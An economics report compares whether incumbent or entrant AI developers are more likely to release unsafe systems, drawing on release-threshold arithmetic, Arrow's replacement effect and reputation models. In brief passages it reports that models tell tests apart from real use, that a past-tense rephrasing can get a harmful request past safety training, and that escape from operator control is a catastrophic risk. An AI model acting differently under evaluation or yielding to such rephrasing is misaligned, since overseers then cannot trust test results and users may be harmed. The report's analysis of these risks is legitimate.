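# Are Incumbent Firms or Entrants More Likely to Release Unsafe AI Systems?

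## What counts as an incumbent, an entrant and an unsafe release

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) largely decide for themselves when a new system is ready for the public. They test it, judge how much risk remains, and then release it, restrict who may use it or hold it back. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review guided by more than 100 experts, found no established mechanism for checking the risks that developers accept before a release. The decision therefore depends heavily on what each company stands to gain and lose, which in turn depends on its market position.

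There are common-sense reasons to expect either newcomers or established firms to be more likely to release an unsafe system. A newcomer has few customers to disappoint and perhaps too little money to pay large damages, so it has less to lose by taking risks. An established firm has a profitable business to defend, and if a rival's AI product threatens that business, the firm may rush out a response before it has finished testing. Part of the conflict comes from the word "defend", because a firm protecting its business has reason to be careful in case its own product fails, but also to hurry in case a competitor moves first.

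### Four meanings of market position

In this report, as in economics, an incumbent is a firm that already earns substantial profits in the market that a new product would enter. An entrant is a firm with little or no existing profit in that market, whatever its size elsewhere. Google is an incumbent in web search, where it now competes with AI systems that answer questions directly. According to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), Google's parent company took in $63.35 billion from search and related services in the third quarter of 2026, and made an operating profit of $40.58 billion across all its businesses. Whether a firm is an incumbent depends on the market. Microsoft is an incumbent in office software and a minor player in search, while Meta is an incumbent in social media and an entrant in almost every other market where AI products compete.

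Firms can also be ranked by capability, which is separate from whether they are incumbents or entrants. The firm with the most capable AI models is the leader, and the firms behind it are followers. This order can change within weeks. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that scores AI models on an index of nine tests, reported on October 27 that Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places. The next day it ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first, although only selected users could try the model yet (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). By November 18 Google's best model was third, behind one model each from Anthropic and OpenAI (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). The order also depends on the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) put OpenAI first on a different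 benchmark, which covers fields such as chip design, finance and law.

A third meaning is size. Anthropic and OpenAI were small companies a few years ago, but *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) gives Anthropic a reported revenue run rate (recent revenue extrapolated to a full year) of $65 billion by the end of July 2026, and OpenAI one of more than $40 billion. OpenAI still had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest quarter, according to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). It also has $130 billion on its balance sheet, according to a source cited in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI thus has large assets but no overall profit to protect. A firm can also count as large because of its owner. The developer xAI, now called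 SpaceXAI, belongs to the rocket company SpaceX, whose AI revenue reached $7.6 billion in the third quarter, according to *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026). That figure includes leases of computing power as well as sales of its chatbot, Grok.

Finally, there is brand, the trust customers place in a company's name across all its products. Brand is harder to measure, and the last column below is only a rough judgement.

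| Firm | Profits in an older product | AI capability, late 2026 | Size and assets | Brand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Incumbent (search) | Third; briefly first in October | Very large | Very strong |
| Microsoft | Incumbent (office software) | Follower in its own models | Very large | Very strong |
| Meta | Incumbent (social media) | Follower; led one of nine tests in October | Very large | Well known |
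| OpenAI | Entrant | Second; first on one other benchmark | Large, loss-making | Strong, through ChatGPT |
| Anthropic | Entrant | First | Large | Strongest among businesses |
| xAI | Entrant | Near the front in August, behind it by late October | Large, through SpaceX | Well known, through its owner |
| DeepSeek | Entrant | Follower, 26 points behind the leader in October | Smallest of the seven | Well known since 2025 |

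Several firms are incumbents under one definition and entrants under another. Anthropic is an entrant if incumbents are firms with older profits, but it leads in capability, and its stock-market listing in November raised $81 billion, according to Landymore. Google had enormous profits but weaker models for much of 2026. It did not return to the top three developers until the end of September, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), with a model that scored 23 points higher than its previous one outside the cheaper Flash line. In August, Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) placed xAI level with OpenAI and behind only Anthropic, but by late October xAI was outside the top six places. Comparing leaders with followers is therefore a poor test of a theory about firms with older profits, because the two definitions classify the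 same companies differently.

### Unsafe releases and unlucky ones

A release is unsafe if the firm knew at the time of a substantial risk of serious harm, or could have discovered one by testing more, whether or not harm follows. For example, a company makes an unsafe release if it launches a medical chatbot that recommended dangerous doses in testing, even if nobody comes to harm. A company that tests its chatbot thoroughly and finds no problem has not made an unsafe release, even if a fault that no available test would have caught later injures a patient.

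Without the words "could have learned", a firm could escape the label by declining to test. The words also require a judgement about how much testing is reasonable, which is difficult to make for AI. Bengio and colleagues note that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that a harmful request can get past a model's safety training when the user merely rephrases it in the past tense. They also describe an experiment in which language models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed. A company that relied on those benchmarks would have had no warning of these errors, though a trial with real users might have revealed them. Whether the release was unsafe therefore depends on whether the company could reasonably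 have run such a trial.

"Substantial" also requires judgement. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, and released the models with added safeguards. Whether those releases were safe depends on how much risk remained with the safeguards in place, which outsiders can rarely check. Developers keep private much of what they know about the safety problems that arose during their work and their models' results on internal tests. The public therefore learns about failures more easily than about risks, and a careless firm that has been lucky may look the same as a careful one.

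### Everyday and catastrophic harms

Some harms from AI are common, such as when a chatbot gives a false answer, helps a fraudster write a convincing message, or encourages a vulnerable user in a dangerous belief. These harms can be grave for the people who suffer them, but they happen often enough for a company to notice them in complaints, estimate their cost and correct the model. The company can treat much of that cost as an ordinary business expense.

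An AI system would cause catastrophic harm if it helped someone make a biological weapon or escaped its operators' control. The probability of this in any single release may be small, and there is little past experience to estimate it from. The damage could also exceed the value of the company responsible. Once a possible disaster is large enough to ruin a firm, making it ten times larger gives the firm no further reason for care, because the firm has nothing more to lose. Fear of losing customers is likely to prevent false answers better than it prevents catastrophes.

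How a model is released affects both kinds of harm. A company that runs its model on its own computers can withdraw or repair it after the first reports of trouble. DeepSeek publishes open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and no developer can recall copies once they are downloaded.

### The release condition

A simple model of the decision makes it possible to keep these considerations apart. Take a firm with a finished system that it can either release now or hold back for more testing. Count the result of holding back as zero, so that every other amount measures a difference from waiting. Four quantities then matter:

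- *p* is the probability of a serious failure if the firm releases the system now.
- *G* is the gain from releasing now rather than holding back, if the system proves safe. It depends on how far the new product would replace the firm's existing sales and on what rivals do.
- *R* is the future profit, on all its products, that the firm would lose after a serious failure, mostly because customers would trust it less.
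- *A* is the amount in damages and fines that the firm would actually pay after a serious failure, which may be far less than the harm.

The system proves safe with probability 1 − *p*, and the firm then gains *G*. It fails with probability *p*, and the firm then loses *R* + *A*. A firm that weighs gains and losses by their probabilities will release now if

(1 − *p*)*G* > *p*(*R* + *A*).

Multiplying out gives *G* − *pG* > *pR* + *pA*. Moving every term with *p* to one side gives *G* > *p*(*G* + *R* + *A*), and so

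*p* < *G* / (*G* + *R* + *A*).

The right-hand side is the firm's threshold, the failure probability at which it stops being willing to release.

Suppose an incumbent has *G* = 20, *R* = 300 and *A* = 80, in any unit of money. Its threshold is 20 / (20 + 300 + 80), or 5%. An entrant with *G* = 50, *R* = 40 and *A* = 10 has a threshold of 50/100, or 50%. If each has a system with a 10% chance of serious failure, the incumbent's expected gain is 0.9 × 20 = 18 and its expected loss is 0.1 × 380 = 38, so it holds the system back. The entrant's expected gain is 0.9 × 50 = 45 and its expected loss is 0.1 × 50 = 5, so it releases its system.

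The numbers are hypothetical. They reflect the common assumption that an entrant gains more from a launch and loses less from a failure than an incumbent does. Different numbers could reverse the result, so later sections change one term at a time to see which ones can reverse it.

The four meanings of market position affect different terms in this calculation. Profits from an older product mainly affect *G*, and brand mainly affects *R*. Assets limit *A*, because a firm can pay damages only from its assets or insurance. A lead in capability may affect *G*, because a firm that is well ahead loses less by waiting. It may also affect *p*, because a more capable system may be able to do more damage.

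A firm's threshold measures its willingness to take a risk, but how often it makes unsafe releases also depends on the systems it has to release. An incumbent with a strict threshold can do more harm than an entrant that would accept a 50% chance of failure, if the entrant's systems are safe and the incumbent's are dangerous. In practice, *p* is the firm's own estimate, so a company that has tested little, or whose managers badly want to launch, may believe that the risk is below its threshold when it is well above.

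### External harm

Even the careful incumbent may accept too much risk, because the release condition includes only the firm's own losses. It leaves out external harm, which is harm to others that the firm does not pay for. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an AI system that lets people create sexual images of someone without their consent. The victim suffers the psychological and social harm and may not be a customer of the company. Firms have less reason to prevent harms that are spread thinly across many people, appear late or are hard to trace to their source. Legal liability only partly solves this problem, since it is often unclear how much responsibility falls on the developer, the application maker or the user.

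Suppose a serious failure would do 1,680 of harm to other people. The incumbent pays 80 of this, which leaves 1,600 of external harm. If it had to count that amount too, its threshold would fall from 5% to 20/2,000, or 1%. With a system that has a 3% chance of failure, the incumbent expects to gain 0.97 × 20 = 19.4 and lose 0.03 × 380 = 11.4, so it releases the system for an expected net gain of 8. Other people bear an uncompensated expected loss of 0.03 × 1,600 = 48. The entrant would pay only 10 of the 1,680, and counting the rest would cut its threshold from 50% to about 2.8%.

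A full account would also include the benefits to users beyond the price they pay, which are a reason to release sooner. It would leave out any part of *G* that the firm merely takes from its competitors. These corrections could matter a great deal for a product whose worst fault is an occasional false answer, but they matter much less for a catastrophe. With external harm of 100,000, the thresholds that count all losses would be about 0.02% for the incumbent and 0.05% for the entrant, while the firms would still act on thresholds of 5% and 50%.

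## How existing profits slow an incumbent, and how a rival's launch reverses this

In the example above, the incumbent gained 20 from releasing its new system and the entrant gained 50. The standard economic explanation for such a difference is that an incumbent's new product takes some of its customers from the incumbent's old one. This explanation applies only to firms that profit from an older product, not to firms that are merely large or ahead in AI capability.

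### Arrow's argument

The argument goes back to Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), which compares what an inventor would earn in two industries from a cheaper way of making an existing product. In one, a monopolist makes the product, and nobody else can enter or invent. In the other, many firms compete to make it, and an inventor charges them a royalty on each unit they produce by the new method.

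If the monopolist earns profit *P* before the invention and *P*′ after it, it gains only *P*′ − *P*. In the competitive industry, an inventor whose method is cheap enough can collect all of *P*′ in royalties, and there is nothing to subtract because competition had kept profits on the old method at zero. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006), a survey of research on competition and innovation, follows the economist Jean Tirole in calling the monopolist's disadvantage the replacement effect.

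Suppose that customers buy 100 − *x* units at a price of *x*, and that each unit costs 60 to make. A monopolist maximizes its profit by charging 80, selling 20 units and earning 400. If an invention cuts the unit cost to 10, the monopolist's best price is 55, at which it sells 45 units and earns 2,025, a gain of 1,625. An inventor who licenses the same method to competing firms gains the full 2,025. The inventor gains 400 more than the monopolist because the monopolist was already earning 400.

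The result also holds for smaller inventions. If the cost falls only to 40, the inventor can charge a royalty of at most 20, because firms facing a higher one would go back to the old method. Competing firms sell 40 units at a price of 60, so the inventor earns 800. The monopolist would cut its price to 70 and earn 900 instead of 400, a gain of 500. Arrow proved that, in general, the monopolist gains less than an inventor who licenses to competing firms. For small inventions, this is because the monopolist's gain is less than the saving per unit times the number of units it sells afterwards, and it sells fewer units than competing firms would.

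Arrow wrote about the decision to invent, whereas a firm deciding on a release has already paid for its research. Profit that the old product would have earned anyway must still be subtracted when calculating *G*, the gain from releasing now. Arrow's argument is harder to apply to AI because it also assumes a secure monopolist, and few AI incumbents are that secure. He classed a temporary monopoly that newcomers could challenge as closer to competition.

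### The threatened monopolist

In 1982, Richard Gilbert and David Newbery modeled a monopolist and an entrant competing for a patent on a new technology. As Gilbert later described the model, whichever firm spends more on research is certain to win. The monopolist keeps its monopoly if it wins, but otherwise must use its old technology to compete against the entrant.

Suppose a monopolist earns *M* if it wins the patent. If an entrant wins instead, the monopolist earns *I* and the entrant earns *E*. The monopolist would spend up to *M* − *I* to win, and the entrant, which has no existing profits, would spend up to *E*. The monopolist therefore outbids the entrant whenever *M* is greater than *I* + *E*, meaning that one monopolist earns more than two competitors combined. This is usually true, because competition lowers prices. The exception is a "drastic" invention, one so good that the old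 technology can no longer compete with it. The entrant would then earn as much as the monopolist could, so the two would bid the same.

The monopolist's existing profits give it a reason to wait if it is secure and a reason to hurry if it is not. The reason to hurry depends heavily on the assumption that the firm that spends more is certain to win. *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (Reinganum, 1983) drops that assumption. In its model, more spending on research raises the chance of a discovery in any given month but never guarantees one. The monopolist keeps earning its old profit until somebody succeeds, and its own research brings that day closer, whereas the entrant has no existing profit to lose.

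The effect is clearest for a drastic invention. If the entrant is unlikely to succeed, the monopolist gains only the difference between its new and old profits, as Arrow said. If the entrant is almost certain to succeed soon, the old profit will disappear anyway, and both firms have the same reason to invest. Between these extremes the monopolist always has the weaker incentive, so it spends less. Reinganum extended the result to some non-drastic inventions, but Gilbert notes that it does not hold for all of them. When the old technology remains a close substitute for the new one, one can easily construct cases where the monopolist spends more than twice as much as the entrant. Etro, in *Innovation by Leaders*, also reversed the ranking by assuming that anyone can enter the race and that the monopolist can commit to its investment in advance.

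These models are about patents, which exclude competitors by law, whereas launching a chatbot only makes competitors' task harder. An incumbent can also pre-empt a rival without releasing anything. Rasmusen (1999), in *Entry*, a textbook chapter, describes a version of the race in which the incumbent wins the patent but leaves it unused, because using it would cost more than it added to profits. An incumbent also has less need to rush out its own AI model if it can license a start-up's. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, showed that if firms can sell their patent rights, an entrant that is better at research always wins the race and pre-emption never occurs.

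The pre-emption result applies only when a single incumbent holds the whole market. If many firms share the old market, each would bear only a small part of the loss from a new competitor. Gilbert cites a model in which the entrant then bids more for a small improvement than any of the existing firms.

### What a rival does to the threshold

Existing profits and a rival's launch affect safety by changing *G*. Suppose the incumbent earns 100 from its old product and would earn 120 with the new one, so *G* is 20. If an entrant launches a competing product, the incumbent's profit falls to 40 if it holds back its own system, and to 90 if it releases too. A release that kept the entrant out would be worth 120 − 40 = 80, and one that matched the entrant afterwards would be worth 90 − 40 = 50. The incumbent's possible losses, *R* + *A*, stay at 380.

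| Situation | Profit if it holds back | Profit if it releases | Gain *G* | Highest risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent, no entrant in prospect | 100 | 120 | 20 | 5% |
| Incumbent, release keeps the entrant out | 40 | 120 | 80 | About 17% |
| Incumbent, entrant has already launched | 40 | 90 | 50 | About 12% |
| Entrant | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50% |

The secure incumbent does not release a system that has a 10% chance of serious failure. After an entrant launches, the incumbent expects to gain 0.9 × 50 = 45 and lose 0.1 × 380 = 38 from releasing the same system, so it releases it.

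An incumbent may also react before any rival has launched. Suppose it thinks an entrant will launch with probability *q* if the incumbent waits, and that it could prevent this by launching first. Waiting is then worth 100 − 60*q* on average, and *G* is 20 + 60*q*. The incumbent will release the system with a 10% risk if it puts *q* above about 37%, and a false rumour of a competing product could be enough to raise its estimate that far.

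These figures overstate the gain from launching first if the entrant would come in anyway. The incumbent would then end up with about 90 instead of 120, and its gain would be 50. How much an early release discourages rivals depends on first-mover advantage, the extra market share that a firm keeps by launching first. But the calculation may understate the pressure on the incumbent, because it holds *R* fixed. A rival's launch could take away some of the future profit that a failure would have put at risk, which would make the incumbent more willing to accept risk.

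The entrant's gain of 50 also depends on what the incumbent does. If the incumbent follows and earns 90, and the two firms together can earn no more than 120, the entrant gets at most 30 and its threshold drops from 50% to 37.5%. An entrant that expects a quick response should therefore be somewhat more careful, unless it can launch early enough to discourage one. *Disruptive Timing*, a theoretical analysis of an entrant facing an incumbent, finds that the entrant sometimes does better by rushing and sometimes by delaying. Either can make it harder for the incumbent to justify a response.

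In this example, the threat of entry gives the incumbent more to gain from releasing than the entrant has, but the incumbent is still much more cautious. It would accept the entrant's 50% risk only if its own possible losses fell from 380 to 80. The replacement effect and its reversal can explain why a careful firm becomes less careful, but they can make it more reckless than the entrant only if it also has little to lose from a failure.

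### Evidence from hard disks

Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, measured both effects in the computer hard disk industry. Desktop computers used drives with 5.25-inch disks during the 1980s, and 3.5-inch drives replaced them during the 1990s. Igami investigated why the established manufacturers moved to the smaller drives later than newcomers did.

Igami (2013), in the working-paper version, used data from a trade publication that recorded the world's drive manufacturers every year. The data included 259 yearly observations of individual firms between 1981 and 1998, along with prices and the number of drives shipped. These records show what firms did, but not what an incumbent would have done without an old product to protect. Igami therefore built a model of the industry in which each incumbent decides every year whether to quit, continue with the old drives or pay to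 adopt the new ones, while potential entrants decide whether to come in.

Igami first estimated how readily buyers switched between the two drive sizes, and used this to calculate what each kind of firm would earn against any number of competitors. Igami then estimated the adoption costs that best explained the firms' actual decisions. With these estimates, Igami simulated the industry's history without the replacement effect by splitting each incumbent into two independent firms, one that made old drives and one that could make new drives without considering the profits from old ones.

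Delay was measured as the average gap, over the first half of the period, between the percentages of entrants and incumbents that had adopted the new drives by each year. In the 2013 version, the gap was 10.3 percentage points. It fell to 5.3 points in the simulation without the replacement effect. It grew to 16.5 points in another simulation, where firms ignored how their decisions affected rivals and so had no reason to pre-empt them. The published version attributes at least 57% of the gap to the replacement effect.

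Competition thus led incumbents to adopt the new drives sooner, but still later than entrants, even though Igami estimates that adoption cost incumbents less than half as much. That estimate includes the expense of entering the industry in the entrants' cost. The timing of incumbents' decisions also fits the theory of pre-emption. An incumbent's estimated chance of adopting in a given year rose to 37% by 1988, just before demand took off, and then fell to 1%. By then about a dozen firms were making the new drives, and joining them was no longer worth the cost. An incumbent that doesn't adopt early may therefore never adopt, whereas the incumbent in the worked example still gained 50 by following.

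The estimates depend on assumptions that may fit AI poorly, such as that firms correctly foresaw future demand and production costs. Hard disks were also the best-known example of established firms losing out to newcomers before Igami studied them, so the replacement effect may be weaker in a more typical industry. But the study shows that this effect can outweigh both an incumbent's fear of rivals and its cost advantage.

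### Why later is not always safer

Igami found that, across five generations of hard disks, the incumbents that adopted a new size did so about two years after the entrants. This delay does not show that the incumbents were more careful, because they did not spend the time looking for dangers. Releasing an AI system later is safer only if the firm uses the time to test and repair it, or if the danger shrinks by itself.

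Some delays improve the product. In a model by Dutta, Lach and Rustichini, one firm launches a low-quality product early, while the other keeps developing the technology, launches a better product later and makes more profit. Contrary to the usual expectation, the early firm may well be the incumbent. If better quality includes fewer dangerous faults, the later firm's customers are safer. But the later firm waits in order to improve its product, whereas a firm that waits to protect its existing sales may not improve anything.

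Rasmusen describes a case from 1976, when the American Romanoff Caviar Company said it had developed synthetic caviar but would not sell it in the United States unless the Soviet Union introduced synthetic caviar first. According to *Business Week*, the company did not want to take sales from its existing caviar. Rasmusen doubts the claims of everyone involved, but a company following this plan would keep a finished product in reserve and launch it as soon as a competitor launched one. An AI developer that did the same might delay for years without learning anything more about the risks.

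The incumbent's small gain from a new product can also discourage testing. Suppose that more testing would reduce the chance of failure from 10% to 4%. The secure incumbent, which would otherwise hold the system back, could then release it for an expected net gain of 0.96 × 20 − 0.04 × 380 = 4, so it will pay at most 4 for the tests. The same tests are worth 6 to the entrant, which would release the system in either case. Once a rival has launched, they are worth about 26 to the incumbent, because it now intends to release the system and a failure would cost it 380. However, every month of testing then also loses it customers.

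If the tests cost 10, the secure incumbent does not test the system. When an entrant launches, the incumbent wants to test, but if testing now costs more than 26 in fees and lost sales, it releases the system with the original 10% risk, so the delay has not made the public any safer. If the tests had cost 3 at the start, the incumbent would have paid for them and released a safer system before the entrant appeared.

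Waiting can also reduce danger without any effort by the firm. Outside researchers may discover faults in similar products, and users may learn which answers not to trust. But if the firm keeps adding capabilities, the system it eventually releases may be more dangerous than the one it held back.

### When the new product helps the old one

The replacement effect disappears if customers buy the new product in addition to the old one. In the worked example, the incumbent's new product brought in 60 but took 40 from the old one, so total profit rose only from 100 to 120. If it takes nothing from the old product, *G* is 60 and the highest risk the incumbent accepts is 60/440, or about 14%. If it also makes the old product more attractive and adds 10 to that product's profit, *G* is 70 and the highest accepted risk is about 16%. The incumbent then gains more from a release than the entrant does,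 and accepts nearly as much risk with no rival threatening it as it did to keep one out.

Arrow's proof concerned cheaper methods of production, so it does not rule out a monopolist gaining more than an entrant from a new product. A firm with a new method has no use for the old one, but a firm with a new product can keep selling the old product to customers who will not pay for the new one. Gilbert cites a model by Greenstein and Ramey (1998) in which selling both makes the new product worth more to a monopolist than to an entrant, for some patterns of customer preferences. *Product Innovation Incentives*, a later theoretical paper, compares a monopolist that would sell both products with a firm that would sell the new one against a competitor's old one. In its main model, the monopolist has the stronger incentive to innovate if the new product is of higher quality than the old, and the weaker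 incentive otherwise. Existing profits are most likely to slow an incumbent when the new product would make the old one obsolete.

Microsoft and Google may face different incentives even though both are incumbents. An AI assistant inside office software can add to Microsoft's profits, since customers have to keep paying for the software to use the assistant. An AI system that answers questions directly could cost Google money, because a user who already has the answer may never see the advertisements beside the search results. This is one possible reason Google released its chatbot only after ChatGPT appeared. It can be hard to predict how much of a firm's existing business an AI product will replace, and even afterwards nobody can observe what Google would have earned from search without AI competitors.

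## How much reputation each kind of firm has to lose

The incumbent in the worked example stayed more cautious than the entrant even when a rival threatened its business. The main reason was that *R*, the future profit that a serious failure would destroy, was 300 for the incumbent and 40 for the entrant. Economic theory supports such a gap only under certain conditions. Brand is the kind of market position that matters most here, and a firm can have a brand without profits from an older product, as OpenAI does through ChatGPT.

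### The price of a good name

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, concluded that when buyers cannot judge quality in advance and no court enforces a firm's promises, the firm will avoid selling shoddy goods only if it charges more than the cost of careful production. The higher price gives it future profit that it would lose by selling shoddy goods.

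Suppose a firm earns a premium of *m* per customer each year for as long as customers trust it, and would save *s* per customer by cutting quality. Customers discover the lower quality after a year and never return. At an interest rate of *i*, a yearly premium that starts next year is worth *m*/*i* today, so the firm keeps its quality high if

*m*/*i* > *s*.

If the careful version of a product costs 10 per customer and the careless version costs 6, *s* is 4. At 5% interest, the premium must exceed 0.05 × 4 = 0.20, so the price must be above 10.20. At a price of 10.10, the future premium is worth 0.10/0.05 = 2, which is less than the 4 the firm saves by cheating, so it does better by cheating. For an AI developer, cutting quality might mean skipping safety tests. Each customer contributes *m*/*i* to *R*.

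Klein and Leffler assumed that every customer hears about cheating at once, but still found that a firm in perfect competition would always cheat, because its price only just covers its costs. A price war between AI developers could therefore make all of them less careful. But a company that loses money overall, such as OpenAI, may still have a premium to protect. The premium is the amount by which its price exceeds the costs it could recover or avoid by leaving the market. Those costs exclude money already spent on research or advertising, which it can't recover by leaving.

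The necessary premium rises steeply when customers are slow to notice poor quality. In an example from Shapiro's (1980) *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, the careful product costs 10. If customers took ten years to discover that the firm had cut quality, it would collect the saving ten times before losing its customers, and only a price above 12.52 would deter it. If customers had a 2% chance of finding out each year, the price would have to be 20. Shapiro gives safety features as an example of quality that is hard to detect even after purchase. A developer that skips tests for catastrophic dangers might sell its model for years before any customer has reason to complain.

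*Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (Shapiro 1983, the published version) describes the premium as a return on the firm's investment in its reputation. A new firm makes that investment by selling at a loss. A careful product costs 10 to make, but customers don't yet believe the firm is careful, so it can charge only 6, the price of a careless product. It loses 4 per customer and later earns a premium worth 4. An established firm that cheats also saves 4 and gives up a premium worth 4. In this model the entrant has as much reason to be careful as the incumbent, because it considers the value of the reputation it hopes to build.

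Size can break this tie, because testing an AI model costs roughly the same however many people will use it, so a firm with more customers saves less per customer by skipping the tests. Klein and Leffler add that news of bad quality travels faster among a large firm's customers, whose friends and relatives are likely to have bought from the same firm. They also calculate that, at a 5% interest rate, some price premium will keep a firm honest unless cheating would increase its sales more than 20-fold. Few manufacturers could expand that much, but a software company with a handful of customers might.

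### One brand over many products

A company that puts an established name on a new product also risks losing the old product's customers. Wernerfelt (1988), in *Umbrella Branding as a Signal of New Product Quality*, compared the name to a bond that the company posts as a guarantee and forfeits if the new product turns out badly. Google's executives cited the company's reputation as a reason for caution when ChatGPT appeared.

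Suppose that 60 of the incumbent's *R* of 300 comes from the new AI product and 240 from older products with the same name. If the company could sell the AI product under a name that nobody connected with the company, *R* would be 60, and the highest risk it accepted would rise from 5% to 20/160, or 12.5%. Rasmusen's *Leveraging of Reputation through Umbrella Branding* cites evidence of such harm to older products from a study of supermarket scanner data. A food company put its brand on a new product that failed, and existing customers then bought less of the original one.

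Cabral (2007) showed in *Optimal Brand Umbrella Size* that selling products under a shared name does not make a company more careful when customers can always recognize poor quality after buying. A company with two products under one name has twice as much to lose, but it can also save twice as much by cutting the quality of both. This argument is weaker for an AI release, because a company cannot quickly save much by making its search engine or word processor worse.

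A shared brand name matters more when customers see only occasional failures. If a careless product has a 30% chance of failing in a given year, two careless products have a 51% chance of at least one failure, so customers who punish the whole brand for any failure will punish a careless company more often. But careful products sometimes fail too, and then the company loses both businesses through bad luck. Cabral found that if the company values future profits highly enough, it earns the most when customers abandon the brand only if both products fail at once. Customers may therefore forgive a trusted brand for a single failure, which reduces *R*. In *Umbrella branding and the provision of quality*, Hakenes and Peitz (2008) found that sharing a name raises quality when the chance that customers detect poor quality is neither very high nor very low.

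Rasmusen adds a condition that favours profitable incumbents. In a competitive market, a firm's premium on its old product is only just large enough to deter it from cheating on that product, so nothing is left to guarantee a second one. A monopolist earns more than this minimum and can guarantee a new product by putting the surplus at risk, which costs it nothing unless it cheats. Google's search profits could guarantee an AI product in this way. A start-up with one product in a crowded market has no such surplus.

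### Firms without a record

In Shapiro's model an entrant is as careful as an incumbent because one year of good work convinces everybody. Diamond (1989), in *Reputation Acquisition in Debt Markets*, studied what happens when good work takes much longer to prove. In this model, borrowers need a new loan every period. Some have only safe projects, some have only risky ones, and the rest can choose between the two. Risky projects pay more if they succeed but are worth less on average. Lenders cannot see which project a borrower picks, only whether the borrower has ever defaulted.

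Lenders cannot tell which new borrowers are risky, so they charge them all a high interest rate to cover defaults. A borrower that can choose between safe and risky projects then keeps little of the profit from a safe one and has little future profit to protect, so it chooses the risky one. As risky borrowers default and drop out, lenders charge the survivors less. The survivors' clean records become more valuable, until they do better by switching to safe projects and staying with them. Diamond suggests the same would happen in markets for goods whose quality buyers cannot observe. Customers pay little for the products of firms without a record, so those firms have little to lose and supply low quality.

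This is the best theoretical reason for giving the entrant an *R* of only 40, but it depends on who the entrants are. If few new borrowers are of the always-risky kind, interest rates start low and reputation immediately gives borrowers a reason to choose safe projects. Reputation never has this effect if safe projects earn too little even at the lowest interest rate. An AI start-up whose customers believe that most AI start-ups are careful would have good reason to be careful from the first day.

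The model also depends on how quickly failures expose careless firms. Suppose half of all new firms are always careless, the other half never fail, and a careless firm has a visible failure in 20% of years. The chance that a firm is careless falls from 50% to about 25% after five years without a failure, and to about 10% after ten. If careless firms have a failure in only 1% of years, five years without one reduce the chance from 50% to only 49%. A developer can therefore build a record of avoiding false answers, but even a long-established company has little evidence to show customers that it will avoid catastrophes.

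An AI company can be an entrant in the economic sense without being one in Diamond's, and the reverse. OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business to protect, but they have sold AI models for years and have records that customers can examine. A large company that has just begun to sell AI models may have a shorter record than either.

### Learning from failures or from successes

Diamond notes that most earlier models of reputation reached the opposite conclusion, that new firms try hardest because people learn most from their first actions. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn (2013), in *Reputation for Quality*, offer a way to reconcile the two views by asking what kind of event changes customers' minds.

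Suppose a firm is worth 300 with an excellent reputation, 40 with a weak one and nothing with a ruined one, and being careful costs 10 a year. If customers learn only from failures, and a careless firm has a 10% chance each year of a failure that would ruin its reputation, being careful saves the excellent firm an expected 30 a year and the weak firm only 4, so only the excellent firm is careful. If customers learn only from successes, and a careful firm has a 10% chance each year of a success that would make its reputation excellent, the weak firm gains an expected 26 a year from being careful. The excellent firm gains nothing because its reputation cannot rise further, so only the weak firm is careful.

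In the full model, set out in Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's January 2010 working version, a firm's quality is either high or low and stays the same until it becomes obsolete at a random moment. The quality that replaces it depends on how much the firm is investing at that moment. A firm's reputation is the probability customers assign to its quality being high, and they pay a price proportional to it. The firm knows its own quality and invests if the cost is less than the rate of obsolescence times the value of having high rather than low quality. That value comes entirely from the firm's future reputation, since customers cannot see quality directly.

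In Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's model, reputations move in cycles when customers learn from breakthroughs that only high-quality firms achieve. A firm with a weak reputation invests in quality until it has a breakthrough, then stops investing until its reputation has declined again. Reputations diverge when customers learn instead from breakdowns that only low-quality firms suffer. Well-regarded firms keep investing to avoid a breakdown, but firms below a certain reputation stop, because customers expect them to be careless and pay them too little to make investing worthwhile. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn cite a study of eBay in which sellers who received negative feedback became more likely to receive it again and more likely to leave, as the breakdown version of the model predicts.

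Customers learn about the capability of AI systems mainly from successes. If a low-ranked developer releases a better model, anyone can try it the same day. Safety has few visible successes, because customers can't tell a model that would never help a terrorist from one that hasn't done so yet. They therefore learn about safety mainly from failures, which gives well-known companies more reason to be careful than obscure ones. This also suggests that a company with a weak enough reputation could neglect safety while still working hard on capability.

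Three features of AI markets weaken this conclusion. The first is that customers may not judge safety separately from capability. When successes are more frequent than failures, the model behaves like a market that learns from successes. With a 20% yearly chance of a success and a 10% chance of a failure, care would be worth 56 a year to the weak firm and 30 to the excellent one. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn point out that better information can make firms less careful, because a failure no longer ruins a firm that has a chance of later success. An AI company that expects its next model to succeed may worry less about a scandal over the current one.

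Most failures are weak evidence about a company's quality. Every chatbot gives false answers, so one more hardly changes a customer's opinion of a company with an excellent reputation. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn find that when no single event is conclusive and investing in quality costs little, firms invest at low and middling reputations but cut back at high ones. In one of their numerical examples, a firm stops investing once customers are 90% sure that its quality is high. A highly regarded AI company might therefore guard well against a major accident but grow careless about ordinary errors.

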